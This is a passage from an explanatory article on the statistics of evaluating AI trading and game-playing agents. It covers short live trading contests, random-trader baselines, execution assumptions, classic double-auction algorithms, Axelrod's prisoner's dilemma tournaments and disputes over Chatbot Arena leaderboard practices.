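The same table applies to an agent's lead over a benchmark, if the evaluator computes the ratio from the daily differences between the two. Recording the account every minute instead of every day gives a better estimate of the risk, but it doesn't shorten the test, because the average return still depends on where the account started and finished. Making many separate bets does shorten the test if the agent has any skill, because it raises the ratio.

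Published tests are far shorter. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month test of four trading programs on several language models, with one decision a day on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. On Tesla stock, InvestorAgent, one of the programs, running on GPT-4.1, had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, compared with 6.00 for buy-and-hold. After two months, the standard error of each ratio is about 2.5. Even if the agent's returns had a correlation of 0.9 with Tesla's, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1, more than twice the lead of 0.47.

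The agent also returned less than buy-and-hold, 40.8% against 46.9%, with smaller swings. Annualized, these returns are 764% and 962%, which assumes the same two months would repeat six times. With the same model, the program beat buy-and-hold on shares of the drug company BioMarin and lost to it on Bitcoin. Qian and colleagues conclude that the choice of program mattered more than the choice of model, but replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.0 Flash inside InvestorAgent cut its ratio on Tesla from 6.47 to 1.60.

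Running an agent on old prices can provide years of results and is the standard test for conventional trading strategies, but it works badly for language models because their training data covers the events being tested. A model trained in 2026, for example, has been trained on text about the crash of March 2020. Evaluators turn to live tests to avoid this look-ahead bias, but providers often replace a model before a live test has run long enough to measure its skill.

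### Alpha Arena and the random trader

The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first edition, in autumn 2025, six models each traded six cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) classes such contests as tournaments rather than measurement programs, partly because they publish profits without detailed records of how each agent operated.

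Around 27 October, partway through the contest, the models from DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) tested whether this required skill by running a program many times that traded at random in the same assets, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. The program matched the best model's profit in about 10% of runs.

That figure overstates the evidence for the leader's skill, because the leader was the best of six. If one random trader has a 10% chance of doing that well, at least one of six independent random traders will do so with probability 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. To show skill, the winner of a contest therefore has to beat the typical best result among the same number of random traders, which is much higher than the typical random trader's result.

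Soon after Ross ran his test, the market turned. Only DeepSeek and Qwen finished with a profit, and both made little. Ross concluded that none of the models had done better than random trading. The contest was also too short to rule out modest skill, since an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would often lose money over a few weeks.

A random trader used as a baseline should match the agent's assets, borrowing, number of trades, holding times and fees. If it borrows less than the agent, for example, its results will vary less, and the agent's ordinary luck will look exceptional. A stricter baseline keeps the agent's own trades but shuffles their dates, which tests the agent's timing.

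Eight models later competed in four more Alpha Arena contests, trading American technology stocks for two weeks with $10,000 each per contest. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital, according to a Bloomberg story that ThinkAdvisor carried in May 2026. These results are much better evidence of a shared weakness than of differences between the models. They come from the same eight models trading the same kind of shares, so they amount to far fewer than 32 independent tests. The count of profitable results is also not adjusted for how the shares themselves performed.

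Trading costs probably explain part of the losses. In the contest where models could see their rivals' performance, Grok 4.20 did best and made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. If each trade were worth $2,000 and cost 0.1%, Qwen would have paid $2,836, over a quarter of its capital, and Grok $316. A random trader with Qwen's habits would lose money in most runs, so comparing Qwen with a break-even line would measure how often it traded as well as which trades it chose.

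The blog Flat Circle followed 11 such arenas. Every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. If eight unskilled traders each have a 30% chance of a profit, at least one will make money 94% of the time, so a profitable winner is little evidence that any model can trade.

### The HKU currency test

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a six-week test that began in April 2026. Ten models traded currencies, precious metals and a share index on live data, each starting with $100,000 and the same tools and borrowing limits. Returns ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek. The release describes Qwen as the most profitable model in one place but lists Kimi as having the strongest return in another.

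Whether these gaps reflect skill depends on how much the accounts fluctuated. If each account had an annual standard deviation of 30%, its six-week return would have a standard deviation of about 10%. Ten independent traders with no skill would then typically finish between about −16% and +16%, a wider range than the one observed. If the annual standard deviation were 10%, they would finish between about −5% and +5%, and both Qwen and DeepSeek would stand out. The same luck would also have moved the accounts by different amounts, because DeepSeek borrowed heavily while GPT-5.4, which ended near break-even, kept its positions small.

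HKU Business School also reports that the trading results don't fully match the models' scores on reasoning tests, and infers that static tests can't fully assess autonomous agents. That may be true, but these results can't show it, because a trading ranking determined mostly by luck would differ from any other ranking. The school itself warns that six weeks of trading shouldn't be treated as a definitive measure of long-term ability.

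### Execution assumptions

Many tests of trading agents, including some on live data, use simulated orders, so the evaluator has to decide the price at which each order is filled. The simplest assumption is that every order is filled completely at the closing price. A real order may arrive late, be only partly filled, or move the price.

Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, tested how much the assumption matters. Twelve trading policies faced the same simulated prices under six execution settings. Five policies used language models to produce a buy or sell signal for each asset, and seven were classical rules such as buy-and-hold. In all but the near-ideal setting, the price of an order was

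$$p_{\text{exec}} = p_{\text{close}}\left(1 \pm \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{spread} + s_0 + \kappa\,\frac{q}{V} + \lambda v\right]\right)$$

with a plus sign for buyers and a minus sign for sellers. The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, $s_0$ is a fixed cost of 0.02%, and *q*/*V* is the order's share of all trading in that period, which captures the agent's own effect on the price. The last term, *λv*, is a tenth of the gap between the period's highest and lowest prices, as a share of the closing price. With a spread of 0.2% and a 2% gap between high and low, an order for $10,000 costs $10 for half the spread, $2 for the fixed cost and $20 for the price swings. Commission adds $1. The agent's own effect was negligible, because each account held only $100,000.

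Xue ranked the policies by Sharpe ratio under near-ideal conditions and under the default setting, in which orders also arrived one period late. The two rankings agreed on 60 of the 66 pairs of policies in calm markets but on only 40 in volatile markets. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.82 in calm markets (95% interval 0.48 to 0.94) and 0.21 in volatile markets (0.00 to 0.52), although the intervals overlap slightly.

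In the volatile markets, classical rules took the first five places under near-ideal execution. Under the default setting, four of the top five were language models. GLM-5 rose from sixth to first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from ninth to second. The price paths were the same, so a paper that used only one setting could have reported that language models trade better or worse than classical rules, depending on the setting. Neither claim would have been sound, because the policies' confidence intervals overlapped in both rankings.

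The instability comes largely from the short test. Each run had only 12 decisions, so Xue estimated each Sharpe ratio from 12 returns, and a delay that changed one or two of them could noticeably change the ratio. Rankings by total return were steadier, with a correlation of 0.70 in volatile markets. Using more assets also helped, with the correlation for 11 of the policies rising from 0.24 with two assets to 0.85 with ten. The effect of longer tests was less regular. For nine policies, the correlation was 0.44 after 12 decisions, 0.83 after 30, 0.39 after 60 and 0.89 after 120.

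Even buy-and-hold's return depends on its starting position. Xue's version started with cash and had to pay for its first purchases. Starting it with the shares instead raised its return by 2.5 percentage points on average in the harshest setting, enough to change whether an agent beats it.

Estimating each agent's costs and subtracting them afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because an agent's rank also depends on how the same frictions affect all the other agents. An agent's own costs and its share of completed orders explained less than 2% of the changes in rank. Xue recommends rerunning the whole test under at least one other plausible setting and publishing how well the rankings agree.

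### When rivals' orders shape the profit

The effect of an agent's own orders was tiny in Xue's experiment, but it is the main source of profit in some markets. The prediction markets in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* use an automated dealer that always offers a price and moves it after each trade. If an agent's purchase moves the price of a "yes" contract from $p_{\text{start}}$ to $p_{\text{end}}$ and the event happens, the agent earns

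$$b \ln\frac{p_{\text{end}}}{p_{\text{start}}}$$

where *b* sets how much money it takes to move the price. Suppose *b* is $100, and a trader called Ana moves the price from 50 to 70 cents before Ben moves it from 70 to 90. If the event happens, Ana earns $33.60 and Ben $25.10. If Ana had been better informed and had moved the price to 85 cents, Ben would have earned only $5.70 for reaching exactly the same conclusion. In the experiment, an AI trader's profit rose with its own intelligence and fell as the average intelligence of its competitors rose.

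Researchers met this problem decades before language models, in simulations of the continuous double auction. Most stock exchanges use this mechanism, which lets buyers and sellers post or accept prices at any time. Each simulated trader receives orders with a private limit price, like a reservation price in bargaining, and its profit is the difference between that limit and the price at which it trades. Over two decades, researchers published a series of trading algorithms for these markets.

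| Algorithm | How a buyer chooses its price |
|---|---|
| ZIC (1993) | At random, up to its limit |
| ZIP (1997) | Keeps a profit margin and adjusts it after trades and new offers |
| GDX (2002) | Estimates from past orders how likely each price is to succeed, and plans ahead |
| AA (2006) | Estimates the price at which the market will settle, and bids more aggressively if its limit is below that |
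| SHVR (2012) | Bids one cent more than the best current bid |
| GVWY (2012) | Bids its full limit |

The trading algorithms SHVR and GVWY came with a public market simulator as simple examples. The others were serious contenders, and most were introduced with evidence that they beat their predecessors. By 2011, AA had beaten ZIP, GDX and human traders, and researchers widely accepted the ranking AA, GDX, ZIP, ZIC, from best to worst.

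### Ways to mix the traders

The evidence for that order came from several kinds of test, which Cliff and Rollins (2020), in *Methods Matter*, set out.

The simplest way to compare two trading agents, A and B, is to fill one market with copies of A and another with copies of B, then compare the profits. This measures how well a group of identical traders does. Like a self-play score, it may be a poor guide to how one of them would do among unfamiliar traders.

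A one-in-many test replaces one trader in a market of B's with an A. It suits a firm considering a switch from B to A while everyone else keeps using B. A balanced-group test gives each algorithm half the buyers and half the sellers, and every A has a counterpart B with the same limit. Researchers at IBM introduced both designs and considered the balanced one the fairest, because it cancels the luck of the limits as a mirrored match cancels the luck of the cards. However, it tests only an even mix of the two algorithms.

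An all-ratios test runs every split between A and B, for example from 1 A and 19 B's to 19 A's and 1 B. In the earlier example, the ranking of agents A and C reversed when easy counterparties made up more than 60% of the pool. In a market, the share of A's affects the mix of counterparties, so an algorithm's advantage can change because more traders adopt it.

Most of these tests count a "win" when A's traders earn more on average than B's in the same session. That can mislead a firm deciding whether to switch. Suppose 20 ZIP traders earn $10 each. One of them switches to another algorithm and earns $9, while the other 19 earn $8 each. The trader that switched wins the session, but it would have earned more by staying with ZIP. The firm has to compare that trader's profit with what it would have earned using ZIP.

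### How AA lost its title

*Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (Snashall and Cliff, 2019) describes a 2015 master's thesis in which Daniel Vach tested AA in different mixes of trading algorithms. When one ZIP trader joined five AA traders, the ZIP trader earned 99.5% of its theoretical profit and the AA traders earned 88.5% of theirs. GDX also beat AA whenever GDX traders made up half of the market or less. Vach then tried 25 mixes that contained at least two of the three algorithms. GDX did best in 14, AA in 10 and ZIP in 1.

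Snashall and Cliff followed with a much larger test on a supercomputer. Each market had 16 buyers and 16 sellers, divided among four algorithms. They ran 100 sessions for each of the 969 ways to split 16 traders among the algorithms. Each type of market therefore needed almost 97,000 sessions, and the whole study ran to over a million, compared with about 25,000 in the original evidence for AA.

In the simplest markets, where supply and demand stayed fixed, AA and GDX performed almost equally well, and which one scored higher depended on which other algorithms were trading. When the other two were ZIP and a variant of it, AA averaged 99.7% of its predicted profit and GDX 98.9%. When ZIC replaced ZIP, GDX averaged 95.8% and AA 95.1%. In markets with sudden or continuous price changes, GDX scored higher than AA in all nine types, averaging 93.8% to AA's 90.0% when ZIP was present.

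Snashall and Cliff conclude that GDX routinely beats AA. Their result is for an average that weights every mix of traders equally, which is a choice of pool. No real market is equally likely to contain every mix, and a firm that knows roughly what its rivals use should look at the results for mixes close to the one it expects to face.

### Thinking time

Another weakness of the million sessions was that Snashall and Cliff's simulator paused the market while each algorithm calculated. They found that GDX took an average of 78 millionths of a second to choose a price, compared with 6 for AA and 5 for ZIP. In a real market, a ZIP trader could act about 15 times while GDX was working out one order.

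Rollins and Cliff (2020), in *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, built a second simulator in which the market keeps moving while the algorithms compute. In each simulator, they ran 500 sessions at each of 19 ratios, or 9,500 sessions per pairing, and counted wins. A few of the printed counts don't add up to exactly 9,500.

| Pairing | Wins without thinking time | Wins with thinking time |
|---|---|---|
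| AA against ZIC | 7,095 to 2,405 | 7,370 to 2,130 |
| AA against ZIP | 7,581 to 1,739 | 4,383 to 5,117 |
| GDX against ZIC | 5,517 to 3,988 | 4,300 to 5,199 |
| GDX against ZIP | 6,538 to 2,962 | 2,574 to 6,926 |

Three of the four results reversed. The totals also hide the effect of the mix of traders. With thinking time, AA still beat ZIP when AA traders were a small minority, but lost when they were more than half of the market. In both simulators, the rarer of GDX and ZIC tended to win. A ranking can't express this pattern, which suggests that traders would keep switching to the scarcer algorithm until neither had an advantage.

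The size of the reversal depends partly on programming. Snashall and Cliff wrote their version of GDX to be easy to read rather than fast, and say that a more efficient version might narrow the gap. In *Time Matters*, Hanifan, Watson and colleagues (2021) modelled reaction speed differently, by letting faster traders act more often, and also found that the simple SHVR could beat AA. Speed matters under both methods, and a trading test measures the code and hardware along with the strategy.

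Cliff and Rollins extended the comparison to all six algorithms, with 1.14 million sessions. With thinking time, AA beat ZIP by 12,441 sessions to 6,559 when the market's underlying price was fixed, but lost by 9,231 to 9,769 when it moved. In the moving market, AA beat GVWY, GVWY beat ZIP and ZIP beat AA, so no single ranking fits all three results. The win rates were only 51% to 54%, but each pairing covered 19,000 sessions, and the smallest margin is almost four standard errors from an even split.

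GVWY's profit comes from prices that other traders have posted. It always bids its full limit, so it earns nothing from an order that waits for somebody to accept it. But if its limit is $1.20 and a seller has already posted $1.00, the exchange completes the trade at $1.00 and GVWY makes 20 cents. Trading this way, it beat GDX by 13,538 to 5,462 in the moving market.

### Language-model traders in mixed markets

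Researchers have begun to run the same kinds of test on language models. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, recreated a market from experiments with people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and the forecasts themselves set the price:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1.05}\left(\text{average forecast for the next period} + 3\right)$$

The asset pays 3 per period and interest is 5%, so the asset is worth 3/0.05, or 60. Each agent has a sixth of the influence on the price, so raising its forecast by 60 raises the price by about 9.5. An agent earns 1,300 in a period for a perfect forecast, 975 if it is off by 3.5, and nothing if it is off by 7 or more.

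In markets of identical agents, Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60, and GPT-5 Mini stayed very close to it, so both would score nearly perfectly on an all-same test. Saxena and colleagues then ran a one-in-many test, placing one agent of either model in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Groups of Qwen3-14B always produced price bubbles, so forecasting 60 was no longer profitable. Both models switched to following the trend, but Gemini reasoned about what the others would predict and adapted better. Over 15 runs, Gemini earned an average of 535.5 per period, while the Qwen agents alongside it earned 387.9. GPT-5 Mini averaged 320.1, less than the 405.8 earned by the Qwen agents in its markets.

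The newcomers also changed the market they were tested in. Gemini sharpened the price swings and GPT-5 Mini dampened them, so the two faced different prices. The comparison is still a fair guide to what each would earn on joining such a market. It measures forecasting, since no agent in the experiment placed an order.

Saxena and colleagues also ran one mix of six different models 50 times with the same instructions. Only two of the six formed bubbles when they traded with copies of themselves. In the mixed market, the price rose above 300, five times the asset's value of 60, and stayed there for at least three periods in about half of the runs. In 30% of runs it stayed close to 60 throughout, and in others a bubble formed after 25 calm periods.

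An evaluator who ran this market once would learn very little about the six agents. The sample size is the number of complete runs, not the 50 periods within a run, because an early rise in price affects everything that follows. Even with 50 runs, the 95% interval for the share of runs with bubbles is about 38% to 66%. The company in the earlier examples faces the same problem if it judges a trading agent by one busy month. Repeated simulations can show how much the result varies by chance, which one live market can't.

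Even when the list of traders is fixed, the mix of those who trade can change. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and changed only the wording of a company announcement. When an announcement of layoffs included an explanation, Mistral's share of the orders in that round rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although Mistral was always a third of the agents. In a preregistered follow-up with six new events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts moved an average of 21% of the active decisions from one family to another. When they reworded the texts, the same families gained and lost share in only three of the six events.

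The models were small, and the experiments measured orders rather than profits. Even so, an evaluator who reports a mix of one third from each family should also report each family's share of the orders and keep the news the same for every agent under comparison.

A pool of different models can also be less varied than it looks. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and set aside the part of each response that pushed the price towards the asset's true value. The rest of the models' responses were correlated, more strongly between more capable models. Averaging over any number of models would at most halve the variance of this remainder. By that estimate, seven models provide about as much variety as two independent traders.

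Ross and colleagues also varied the share of language models in a simulated market from none to all, with the remaining traders buying and selling at random. As the share grew, the price followed the asset's true value more closely, which left less mispricing for each model to profit from. The result reversed when every model read the same misleading commentary, and a market made up entirely of language models had five to seven times the pricing error of a market of random traders. Testing an agent against random traders will therefore tend to overstate what it could earn against other language models. A test that uses only accurate information will also not show the losses the agent could suffer when its rivals all make the same mistake.

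## Comparing scores that come from different pools

Suppose one trading agent makes 10% against random traders and another makes 6% against language models. These returns don't show which agent trades better, because the two faced different counterparties. Comparing such figures directly is probably the most common mistake in claims about agents' skill, and it is just as serious with ratings as with returns.

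### How pools come to differ

In the simplest case, two laboratories run separate tournaments. If one rates its agent at 1,600 and the other rates its own at 1,500, we can't infer from the 100-point gap which agent is stronger, because each laboratory chose its own zero point and entrants.

A leaderboard's current scores may not be comparable with its own past scores if its entrants have changed. Under online Elo, the winner of a match takes points from the loser, so an agent that enters at 1,400, falls to 1,100 and then retires leaves 300 points with the other agents. If ten agents do this on a leaderboard with 30 others, the others' average rating rises by 100 points, although none of them has improved. Organisers also change scales on purpose. In July 2023, FIDE, the international chess federation, received a proposal for a one-time increase in the rating of every player between 1,000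 and 1,999, by almost 400 points near the bottom of that range and almost nothing near the top. If the increase shrank evenly across the range, a player rated 1,500 would move to 1,700.

Agents that choose their own opponents also end up with different pools. Suppose an agent is evenly matched with every program rated 1,500 except one, which it beats 90% of the time because of a quirk in that program's play. If the agent plays only that program, and the program's rating stays near 1,500 because it also plays many others, the agent's rating will climb to about 1,880, even though it would still win only half its matches against the other programs rated 1,500.

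In the student contests that supplied the games for Yang and colleagues, entrants choose their matches freely. In the researchers' own test, an AI agent can request up to 128 practice matches against opponents it picks and gets detailed replays of them, but its rating comes only from matches against the whole pool.

One party can also enter many agents and either have most of them help a favourite or publish only the best score. Both have happened in well-known competitions.

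### Reweighting results to a common pool

If each agent's results are broken down by counterparty type, the evaluator can recalculate both averages using the same mix of counterparties. In the opening example, A averaged 8.0 and B averaged 9.3, but B had met easy counterparties in 90% of its matches. With an even mix, A still averages 8.0 and B averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. With B's mix, A leads 11.2 to 9.3. For a pair like A and C, whose order depends on the mix, the evaluator has to name the mix and give a reason for it.

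This repair needs each agent's average payoff against each type of counterparty and the number of matches behind it. The numbers matter because reweighting makes a result less precise. Suppose B played 900 easy matches and 100 hard ones. With equal weights, the 100 hard matches count as much as the 900 easy ones, and if payoffs are equally noisy against both types, the 1,000 matches are worth only

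$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c w_c^2/n_c} = \frac{1}{0.5^2/900 + 0.5^2/100} = 360$$

matches drawn evenly. Here $w_c$ is the weight on type *c* and $n_c$ the number of matches against it.

Reweighting can't replace missing results. If B had met only easy counterparties and payoffs can run from 0 to 20, its average against an even mix of easy and hard ones could be anything from 5 to 15, a range that includes A's 8.0. Both tests also have to define the types the same way, and one laboratory's "hard seller" may be another's easy one. In a market, a trader's profit depends on everyone present at once, so the evaluator needs results for whole mixes of traders.

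### Joining two rating scales

Ratings from different pools can be compared only if the pools share an agent. Suppose one agent played unchanged in both a spring and an autumn tournament and finished with ratings of 1,650 and 1,450. Autumn ratings are then 200 points lower for the same skill, so a spring rating of 1,700 corresponds to 1,500 in autumn. An agent rated 1,550 in autumn therefore ranks above one rated 1,700 in spring.

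The shared agent, or bridge, has to be the same in both tournaments, including its prompt, tools and harness. Plomecka and colleagues treat a model with a changed harness as a new submission on Game Arena's leaderboard. The converted rating also combines the errors in the agent's own rating and in the bridge's rating from each tournament. If each of these three ratings has a standard error of 15 points and the errors are independent, the converted rating has a standard error of √3 × 15, or about 26 points, and a 95% interval of about ±51 points.

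Several bridges give a more precise conversion and a check on whether conversion makes sense. Suppose three bridges put the gap between the scales at 200, 180 and 100 points, each with a standard error of 20. The average is 160, and the sum of squared deviations, measured in standard errors, is

$$\frac{40^2 + 20^2 + 60^2}{20^2} = 14$$

If all three bridges measured the same gap, this figure would exceed 5.99 only one time in 20, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

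One possible cause is that a bridge changed between tournaments, for instance because a provider updated the model without changing its name. The evaluator can drop that bridge if there is evidence of the change, but not merely because it is inconsistent with the others.

A point can also represent a smaller difference in skill on one scale than on the other. Suppose the bridge agents were rated 1,250, 1,450 and 1,650 in spring, and 1,210, 1,330 and 1,450 in autumn. Each 200 points in spring corresponds to 120 in autumn, so a spring rating of 1,700 converts to 1,480 instead of 1,500. This can happen when one tournament's games involve more luck, or when it combines games that favour different agents. The second cause made Game Arena's overall scale narrower than its scales for single games.

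If the bridges give different gaps with no pattern, the two tournaments probably reward different abilities, and no single conversion is right. In the example with gaps of 200, 180 and 100, the evaluator should then report that a spring rating of 1,700 corresponds to an autumn rating between 1,500 and 1,600, depending on which bridge is used.

If both organisers publish their match records, an evaluator can fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the matches, and the bridges will connect the two groups. This handles the errors properly, but it still assumes that an agent's strength was the same in both tournaments.

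### Replaying against one frozen pool

The most reliable way to compare agents scored in different pools is to run both against the same frozen counterparties, with the same seats and seeds. This avoids assuming that ratings carry over from one set of opponents to another, but it requires working copies of both agents and every counterparty, and money to run the matches. The result applies only to the pool used in those matches.

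Sometimes none of these repairs is possible. Two trading agents may have competed in different months, against different rivals and at different prices, and run on models that their providers have since withdrawn. The evaluator then has no shared counterparties to reweight, no bridge between the pools, and no way to rerun the agents. The evaluator can report each result with its pool but can't rank the agents. Human counterparties pose a similar problem because they learn and can't be kept the same between tests, but an evaluator can recruit a new group and test both agents on it.

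### Why progress can be invisible

In a zero-sum match the two payoffs add up to zero, so the average return in a closed pool is always zero, however much the agents improve. Suppose ten agents play a round robin in January, and by June each has improved enough to beat its January version 76% of the time, a gain of 200 Elo points. The June results can still match January's, because every agent's opponents improved as much as it did. If one agent had gained only 100 points while the others gained 200, it would fall in the table, and its developer might conclude that it had got worse.

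Ratings from games within a pool don't show whether the whole pool has improved. Elo updates with a single *K* leave the average rating unchanged, and in a Bradley–Terry fit the evaluator sets the average by choosing the zero point. To measure improvement between January and June, the evaluator has to save the January agents and play the June agents against them. If the June agents win 76% of those games, that win rate measures the improvement directly.

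### Axelrod's tournaments

In the best-known case, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers in 1979 to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As in the earlier three-player example, each round gave players 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and its opponent got nothing. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the other programs, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random, and Axelrod ranked them by total points.

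The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It also won a second tournament with 63 programs, and many writers took it to be a good general rule for handling conflicts.

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's first tournament with an average of 2.52 points per round. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a re-run of the second tournament using its surviving program code, in which tit-for-tat averaged 2.88. The same program scored higher because the pool was different. Entrants to the second tournament had read Axelrod's analysis of the first, and many wrote programs that cooperated with tit-for-tat. The program in 11th place in the re-run averaged 2.80, so comparing raw scores would rank it above the winner of the first tournament.

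Tit-for-tat's position depends heavily on the pool and the format.

| Pool and format | Tit-for-tat's result |
|---|---|
| First tournament, 15 programs | 1st |
| The same scores without one program, by Graaskamp | 2nd |
| The same scores, three random groups of five and a final | Wins 11.0% of the time |
| Second tournament, 25,000 re-runs | Wins 63% of the time |
| Second tournament, with 1% of moves flipped by accident | 28th of 63 |
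| Second tournament's programs plus 209 others | 57th of 272 |

The third row comes from Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015). *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* used the match scores from the first tournament to try all 756,756 ways of dividing the programs into three groups, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, but the original runner-up won 30.0% of the finals.

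The top eight programs in Axelrod's tournament never defected first, so they all scored about 600 against one another. Their order depended on how they did against the rest, especially Graaskamp's program and Downing's, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against Graaskamp's program, while the runner-up scored 310. Without Graaskamp's program, the runner-up would have averaged 514 per match and tit-for-tat 498.

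However, the 11.0% overstates tit-for-tat's weakness. When the finalists are all programs that never defect first, their totals often differ by only a point or two, so the final is a poor test of which one plays better. The result is good evidence that the first tournament couldn't separate the leading programs, but only weak evidence that the runner-up was better.

Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won. Tit-for-tat came last, because it can never score more than its opponent. Counting wins is a poor measure for this game, since a program can win a match by 5 points after both sides have defected in almost every round. But Axelrod's critics are right that he had to choose a measure and that his choice decided the winner.

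Knight and colleagues found that tit-for-tat's win in Axelrod's second tournament was more robust than its win in the first. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the re-runs and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so different random numbers could easily have produced a different winner. The researchers then added every possible set of one to four newcomers from a library of 209 other programs, creating almost 79 million tournaments. Tit-for-tat won between 61% and 85% of them, depending on the number of newcomers.

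Tit-for-tat did much worse once newcomers outnumbered the original programs. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017) reports that it never won in a separate test with 176 programs, repeated 50,000 times.

Axelrod's tournaments showed that a simple program that returns cooperation and punishes defection earns a lot in a mostly cooperative pool. They didn't show that it would do best in other pools, and Axelrod wrote that a program's success depends on the programs it meets.

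### Entrants that work as a team

In 2004, organisers marked the anniversary of Axelrod's tournaments with a new competition. A small share of moves went wrong at random, and researchers could enter as many programs as they liked. A University of Southampton team entered 112 of the 223 programs, in four groups of 28. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how a group worked.

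Each member opened every match with an agreed sequence of moves, which let members recognise one another. When a member met the group's leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, so the leader earned 5 points per round. Members defected against all outsiders, which lowered the outsiders' scores. The leader that won the competition played ordinary tit-for-tat against outsiders and beat the best rival entry by 13%.

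Rogers and colleagues measured the effect in a test with 18 other programs, where one move in ten went wrong. Before any group joined, plain tit-for-tat came sixth. When a leader and four helpers were added, the leader came first with 2.57 points per round and plain tit-for-tat averaged 2.10, an advantage that came almost entirely from the helpers.

An evaluator who has the full payoff matrix and a list of who entered each program can remove the helpers and recalculate every score. Without the list, the evaluator may not be able to identify the helpers. Slany, who entered a similar group with Kienreich in 2004, showed that no general method can recognise every disguised group from its programs. Limiting entries helps, but not always enough. In 2005 the organisers allowed each institution 20 programs, and Southampton's leader still won the event that included accidental moves by 5%.

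### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Some of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, so they had first-hand data and a stake in the outcome.

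"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies tested many unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they released. It counts 27 such variants from Meta in the period before the release of Llama 4. The count is approximate because it relies on each model's own answer about who made it.

Publishing the best of many scores overstates skill even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

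LMArena disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error. It put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and wrote that the gain fades as new votes arrive.

The two estimates differ mostly because one measures the effect of chance and the other includes real differences between variants. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants will on average be rated about 14 points too high (2.25 standard errors), which is close to LMArena's figure. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With thousands of votes each, most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants. LMArena objects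 that Singh and colleagues chose this spread arbitrarily.

New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the variant that Chatbot Arena's voters like best. The released model's score is then accurate for those voters, but a company that tried 27 variants had more chances to suit them than a rival that entered one. The software developer Simon Willison criticised the operators' first public reply for ignoring the incentive this creates.

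In its fuller response, LMArena partly addressed this by promising that if a company tests more than ten variants at once, the released model's score will be marked provisional until that model has 2,000 new votes. It also wrote that any company may test several variants, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish all scores and limit the number of variants, for instance to three at a time.

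The other dispute is about how often each model appears. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small company. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

Unequal sampling makes some ratings less precise, and the simulated schedules for Game Arena suggest that it can also shift them.

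Companies whose models appear more often also collect more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues found that including Chatbot Arena data in a small model's training raised its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 of the site's prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, but didn't improve its score on a general knowledge test. LMArena objects that a language model judged these answers, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted. The result still suggests that the prompts aren't truly held-out test data for the companies that receive them.

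A leaderboard that keeps retired models compares scores earned at different times. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models on LMArena had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that left in 2023 was therefore rated mostly on English prompts, but it is on the same scale as models rated on the later mix. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

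### What a report has to publish

Knight and colleagues could check Axelrod's second tournament because the entrants' code had survived, while the code of the first is lost. Axelrod's article gives only four of the second tournament's five match lengths, so they had to work out the fifth from the reported average. They also lacked his random seed, so they couldn't reproduce his exact result.

A reader can check a claim about an agent's skill if the report includes:

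- **The agent:** the exact model version, prompt, tools, harness and settings.
- **The pool:** every counterparty with its version, how often the agent met it, who entered it and who chose the pairings.
- **The environment:** the rules, seats, random seeds and scoring, including how the software reads the agents' moves.
- **The payoff matrix:** the average payoff, number of matches and margin of error for each pairing, with crashes and failed deals counted.
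- **All attempts:** every variant that the same party tested, with its score, and how the party chose the one it reported.
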